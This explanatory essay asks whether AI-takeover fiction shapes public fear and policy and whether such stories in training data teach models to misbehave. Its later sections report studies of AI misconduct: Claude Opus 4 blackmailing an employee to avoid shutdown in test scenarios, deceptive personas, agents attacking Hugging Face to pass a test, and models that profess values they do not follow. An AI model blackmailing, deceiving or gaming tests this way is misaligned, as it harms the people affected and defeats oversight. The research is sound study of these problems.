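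The contents of the order also give little evidence that the film influenced it. The order required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated material. Boak and O'Brien connect the labelling with Biden's worry about faked voices and pictures. The order touched on takeover in its definition of the most powerful models, which included any that could evade human control through deception. That could describe the Entity, but AI researchers had been warning officials about the same thing for months and are the more likely source. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

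The film may have made Biden feel the danger more strongly, and Reed's remark supports that. This would be a real influence, though a much smaller one than was reported in the headlines. The evidence for *WarGames* is better because it includes a specific question, an answer and a series of documents that the question prompted.

### What the British public had heard

In 2016, 36 per cent of the British public thought that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). A larger share, 60 per cent, expected robots and AI programs to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

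For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. They took eight ideas from a study of stories about intelligent machines, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked people whether they had heard each one in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. These are the results for the four fears:

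| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| We prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The second row is the closest to a takeover, and Cave and colleagues call it "Uprising", but the statement is only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Somebody could agree with that because computers are better at arithmetic. The first row is closer to Forster's underground rooms and Williamson's humanoids, and in this survey more people had heard of that danger and more expected it.

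People could pick up these ideas from many sources besides fiction. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, most often Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions, compared with two for *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say the number of mentions is too small to support any conclusion. Nobody asked respondents where they got their ideas, and people don't always know. A quarter of those who explained AI in their own words did mention robots, which may be partly due to films.

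Among better-off and better-educated respondents, 47 per cent had heard that computers might overpower us, compared with 39 per cent of the others. This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator. If those pictures were spreading the idea, one would expect tabloid readers to be the most likely to have heard it.

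In a survey by Cave and colleagues, about 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, one replied, "Who is going to ask me?" People who feel this way may well find a story about losing control believable, even if they have never watched one.

### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

People who watch more science fiction are very slightly more afraid of AI. In the Chapman Survey of American Fears in May 2015, a representative sample of 1,541 adults rated how afraid they were of artificial intelligence, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots replacing workers, and of people trusting AI to do work, from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The average over the four questions was 1.93, just under "slightly afraid", and about a quarter of the sample was afraid or very afraid. People also rated how often they watched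 science fiction, from 1 to 7.

The correlation between watching science fiction and fear was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in fear that goes along with watching, which is about 0.36 per cent. Fear scores had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.90, so someone who watched one standard deviation more science fiction than average would score only about 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.05 points higher on the four-point scale. By comparison, people who had finished high school but gone no further scored 0.31 points higher than people with a university degree.

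Other fears went along with the fear of AI much more closely:

| | Correlation with fear of robots and AI | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of drones | 0.36 | 13% |
| Fear of loneliness | 0.25 | 6% |
| Fear of unemployment | 0.23 | 5% |
| Watching science fiction | 0.06 | 0.4% |

Some people are probably more fearful than others about most things. The question about viewing was also a poor measure of how much people watched takeover stories, because it grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies. A better question might have shown a stronger relationship.

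Even a strong correlation between watching these films and fearing AI would not show that the films caused the fear. People who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about them, and a gloomy temperament could lead people both to worry and to enjoy gloomy films. Many science fiction fans also like technology, and if that makes them less afraid, it could hide a real effect of the films.

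News coverage may matter too. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked a representative American panel about AI and found that people described it both as social progress and as a Pandora's box. Following technology news predicted whether they used either description, so frightening ideas about AI need not come from films.

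### Killer robots and the Hunger Games

To tell whether films change people's views or people choose films that suit the views they already hold, researchers have to assign who sees what. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter partly did this in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They wanted to know whether films had turned Americans against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents complain that this is scaremongering borrowed from the cinema.

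Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions said "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons". Neither the order nor the wording had a significant effect on the views of the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same about the wording in an earlier survey, and concluded that the robots scare people whatever they are called.

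People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the keenest fans were more opposed still if they had answered the questions about films first. The first result is another correlation, but the second is better evidence of cause, because people were randomly assigned to be reminded of the films. However, that effect appeared only in a small group, after researchers had looked at several, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

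The finding that everyone else was unaffected also has limits. With 500 people in each half of the sample and opinion fairly evenly divided, the two halves could differ by about 6 percentage points by chance. Young and Carpenter could therefore have missed an effect of three or four points. They also tested only a reminder of films that people had already seen, perhaps many times. If *The Terminator* had frightened the whole country in 1984, it would have frightened both halves equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

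Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write American policy on autonomous weapons, is struck by how often the *Terminator* films come up in debates about these weapons. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre, he wonders whether people would fear the weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films. Nobody can answer that, because there is no country without the films to use as a comparison. When asked for their reasons in their own words, most of Young and Carpenter's respondents gave moral or tactical ones and did not mention science fiction. That is some evidence against Scharre's suspicion, though people may give a respectable reason for a fear they picked up from films.

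Stories can change political attitudes in the short term. In three experiments described in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris assigned some people to stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which the young rebel against a tyrannical government. Afterwards, these people were more willing than others to say that radical action, even violence, could be justified. A similar experiment on AI takeover would show some people *Colossus* and others an equally good film about something else, then ask both groups about AI some weeks later. This would be much more informative than another survey of what people like to watch.

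### The Terminator in the newspaper

Even people who avoid science fiction see its images in the news. In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI, attended by more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and officials. The Royal Society's resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, notes that many British news outlets favoured images of the Terminator when they wrote about AI safety. It explains that editors in a hurry need a picture that readers recognise at once, and AI itself doesn't look like anything. Film studios similarly prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes.

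By 2026 journalists had real incidents to write about, and the link with fiction is harder to see. IBTimes UK ran the headline "Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears" on a story about OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. Boak and O'Brien had used "rogue" for the Entity three years earlier. The word suggests a character who has turned against its masters, which fits the Entity better than agents looking for a way to pass a test. But people spoke of rogue elephants and rogue traders long before rogue AI, so the headline is weak evidence that anybody had a film in mind.

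In another 2026 article, Cooper openly used the series *Pluribus* to introduce Anthropic's blackmail tests and the real rules for messages from space. The Royal Society had recommended a similar approach, in which researchers start with familiar stories and then explain where the stories are wrong, but this works only on readers who reach the explanation.

### Do takeover stories distract from present harms?

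The Royal Society's main complaint was that false fears may misdirect public debate. People thinking about implausible robots may overlook existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile computer systems, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. Politicians might then regulate the wrong things, either because the stories have misled them or because voters want them to.

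This complaint assumes that the fears are false. The report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, which was a common view in 2018 but is much harder to defend now. A true fear can still distract people from more serious dangers, but someone has to compare the dangers to show that it does.

The same report also contains a point in favour of frightening stories. Some participants who had worked on nuclear power thought extreme fear had partly helped their field, because it pushed engineers and regulators to take safety seriously from early on. But fear of nuclear power has also helped keep coal plants open, and coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear power has.

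The claim that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms is easier to test than the claim that films cause fear. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested the claim about distraction. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about benefits. All then said how worried they were about various risks.

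The warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present ones.

If attention to one danger used up attention to another, worry about present harms should have fallen at least a little, and Hoes and Gilardi had enough participants for a good chance of detecting a drop. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but objects that Hoes announced it as a comparison with "sci-fi doom". The writer finds the phrase insulting and adds that if it shows a bias, it is one against the side her finding helped. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about this way of making a danger sound unlikely merely by mentioning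 the kind of story that features it.

But an experiment on individuals doesn't measure how institutions divide their time and money. A participant can read a headline in a few seconds and report two worries in a questionnaire without choosing between them. A parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and money that a research council spends on preventing takeover can't also go to studying biased software. Critics who say that takeover stories distract people usually have these institutions in mind at least as much as the individual reader.

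Biden's order is one example of an institution doing both. It covered safety tests for the most powerful models and also privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, partly because unions and civil rights groups had pressed the White House about harms that were already happening. The film at Camp David evidently didn't keep these issues out of the order. But one order doesn't settle the question, and a government with less time or fewer people pressing it might have had to choose.

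Some people who want stricter control of AI object to takeover stories for a different reason, which is that they don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have trouble picturing themselves in a story about extinction. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a stake in which message works best but also a reason to want the right answer. Their result fits the British survey of 2019, in which more people worried about relying too much on machines than about machines becoming more powerful than us.

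## Takeover stories in the training data of AI models

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text that include takeover stories, plot summaries of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and arguments about whether such events could happen. Some researchers fear that a model may learn from this text how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. If these researchers are right, the stories could help cause the danger they describe, even if they have had little effect on human readers.

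### How a model could learn to play HAL

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers give it passages, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token more probable. A model trained on enough text about *2001* will continue "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid" with HAL's refusal. To predict fiction well, the model must go beyond memorising famous lines and learn to predict what a jealous husband or a frightened child would do in an unfamiliar story. It learns to predict what an AI would do in the same way.

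Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The assistant is in effect a character that the model has learned to play. Nobody can write examples for every situation, so in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in general.

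Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. This hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, applies to research papers and news as well as fiction. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called it "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

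Models can learn behaviour from descriptions of it. Transformer mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic reported that something similar happened by accident when Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training. The company thought the likely cause was transcripts from its own published research on deception, which are not fiction.

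*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic study of which internal features became active when people asked a model about itself. One of the strongest represented an AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. This shows that the model associated questions about itself with a familiar plot, but a model can make this association without acting on it.

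Turner notes that real misbehaviour often closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may also have been correct, or researchers may find mainly what they expect to find.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

The best way to test the effect of these stories is to train otherwise similar models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a later stage called midtraining. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most material about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. They trained others on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total,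 in which AIs behaved either badly or well in dangerous situations.

The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Another AI model had written the 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. For one question, based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to say whether it would make its own successor loyal to the developers or to itself.

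The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the artificial documents covered. The last column gives the results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
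| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 9% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect confusion more than misalignment. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. The fall to 9 per cent and the results for documents added at the end are much clearer. Good examples also reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on 1,503 questions about scenarios that the documents did not cover.

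About two-thirds of the advantage from good examples survived post-training, but less than half of the advantage from filtering did. The model trained on text about bad AIs throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. The result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that more text about bad AIs makes a model behave worse.

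The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck. The test also asked models to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. OLMo-2, a public model of similar size with different training, chose the misaligned action only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the same instruction, so a model can apparently do well on this test without specially added good examples in its training data.

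The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of novels. The filter removed fiction, news and research together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried hopeful fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, it worked far worse than short documents about AIs making dangerous choices. They suggest that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply a lesson from a story set on the Mississippi to an AI designing its successor. If so, a long novel about a malicious computer may not teach such a model much either.

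### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has blamed fiction most directly. In the blackmail tests mentioned earlier, the AI learns from a company's email that the employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic said it believes the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

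Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are a little more careful in the company's technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*. They write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and they think it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. They also blame Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not prepared the model to act by itself with tools such as email.

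The researchers' evidence is all self-reported. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that safety training had improved the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. The researchers then trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Misconduct fell, although the stories weren't written about blackmail or similar tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

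If Anthropic's figures are right, this is good evidence that stories can improve a model. It is weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, because the company added good stories without removing the bad ones. The model had also learned from thrillers and court reports in which people blackmail one another. Fiction wasn't the most efficient way to reduce misconduct. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas cut misconduct on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

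OpenAI, also reporting on its own models, got less encouraging results with the documents from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that documents about bad AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

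### Could rewards produce the same behaviour?

The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning would produce the bad behaviour whatever text the model had been trained on. If deceiving the scoring system raises the model's score, training strengthens deception. This would fit the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to pass a test.

A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argued that AIs in stories seek power and resist shutdown because this helps with almost any goal, and that real AIs would do it for the same reason. One model in Anthropic's blackmail test, which had been instructed to serve American interests, similarly reasoned that it could not serve them after being shut down. But a model can also learn to write that kind of reasoning from stories, so the explanation it gave doesn't show whether its behavior came from its goal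 or from the stories.

Some researchers who work on pretraining take the rival explanation seriously. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind Tice's experiment, says that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. *Constitutional midtraining* found that a later round of training on examples gave all its models a tendency to blackmail, though earlier training on a constitution reduced this tendency. The later round used no rewards, but the result shows that a bad tendency can appear after pretraining.

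Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training overrides the effect of texts a model was trained on earlier. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This figure fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that put profit above the charter.

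In a separate test on a smaller model, the charter documents raised the share of fair choices by about 34 percentage points when the later training used examples, but by only 8 when it used rewards without written reasoning. The test used a simple game about shipping, and Baines and colleagues warn that companies may have better methods. Still, the result suggests that a modest amount of later training can outweigh the effect of training on a large amount of text.

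The two explanations can also work together. According to Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans thinks most sophisticated behaviour in models comes from the characters they play, but that cheating for reward may reveal a motive outside the character. Tice and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that it is less likely to spread to other situations. The technique's success suggests that the effect of a reward depends partly on how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour, and the model may have learned that interpretation from text.

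An experiment to separate the causes would need four versions of a capable model, two trained on ordinary text and two on text without AI villains. One of each pair would then go through reinforcement learning that sometimes rewards cheating or seizing resources, and the other through similar training without those rewards. Researchers would run the same realistic tests on all four.

| AI villains in the text? | Misconduct rewarded? | Result if reading is the cause | Result if reward is the cause |
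|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Misbehaves | Behaves |
| Yes | Yes | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
| No | No | Behaves | Behaves |
| No | Yes | Behaves | Misbehaves |

If only the model trained with both villain stories and bad rewards misbehaved, neither cause would be enough on its own. Another model, trained on the research papers but not the fiction, would show whether novels and films in particular matter. Anthropic's published experiments come close to this kind of test, since the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent cheating where the rewards encourage it.

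Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. A model with ten times the parameters and thirty times the text would need about 300 times as much computation, which would cost about $15 million. The experiment requires only two such runs, because each pretrained model can go through both kinds of reward training. A large AI company could afford this, but few universities could.

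### Removing the villains or adding better examples

Filtering hardly affected general ability in Tice's experiment, where the average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 to 48 per cent. But the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text, and a model that knows little about dangerous AI would be less useful to people trying to prevent such AI. It might also be easier to corrupt. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter argued that a model that didn't understand cheating for reward would be less able to correct itself if training accidentally rewarded cheating. The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI.

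A narrower filter, which removes descriptions of security measures but keeps stories such as *Colossus*, may make more sense. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that without those descriptions, an AI would have to work out for itself how to get round the measures, and it might make mistakes that people could catch.

Developers could also keep the stories and label them as good or bad examples. Transformer says filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text, but a model might learn from labels to recognise bad examples that nobody had labelled. Somebody would have to choose the labels, though, and a hurried labeller could easily mark Asimov's Machines as good because they keep the peace and remove their opponents only in secret.

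In Tice's experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, so novelists don't need to stop writing about hostile AI. The *AI 2027* team has suggested giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people, and Transformer reports that one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore something similar. Adding examples can take little computing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from one billion extra tokens at the end of training, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and half of those were good examples. General ability fell by about 2 percentage points, or 4 when the examples were included throughout training, though some of that may be chance.

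Whether the benefit would last is less certain. A summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their behaviour before post-training, which helps if they started with good examples. In the shipping experiment, however, a few conflicting examples undid the effect of the charter. After the model had switched to putting profit first, its answers still repeated the charter and expressed a preference for following rules, so anyone who only talked to it would have thought the training had worked.
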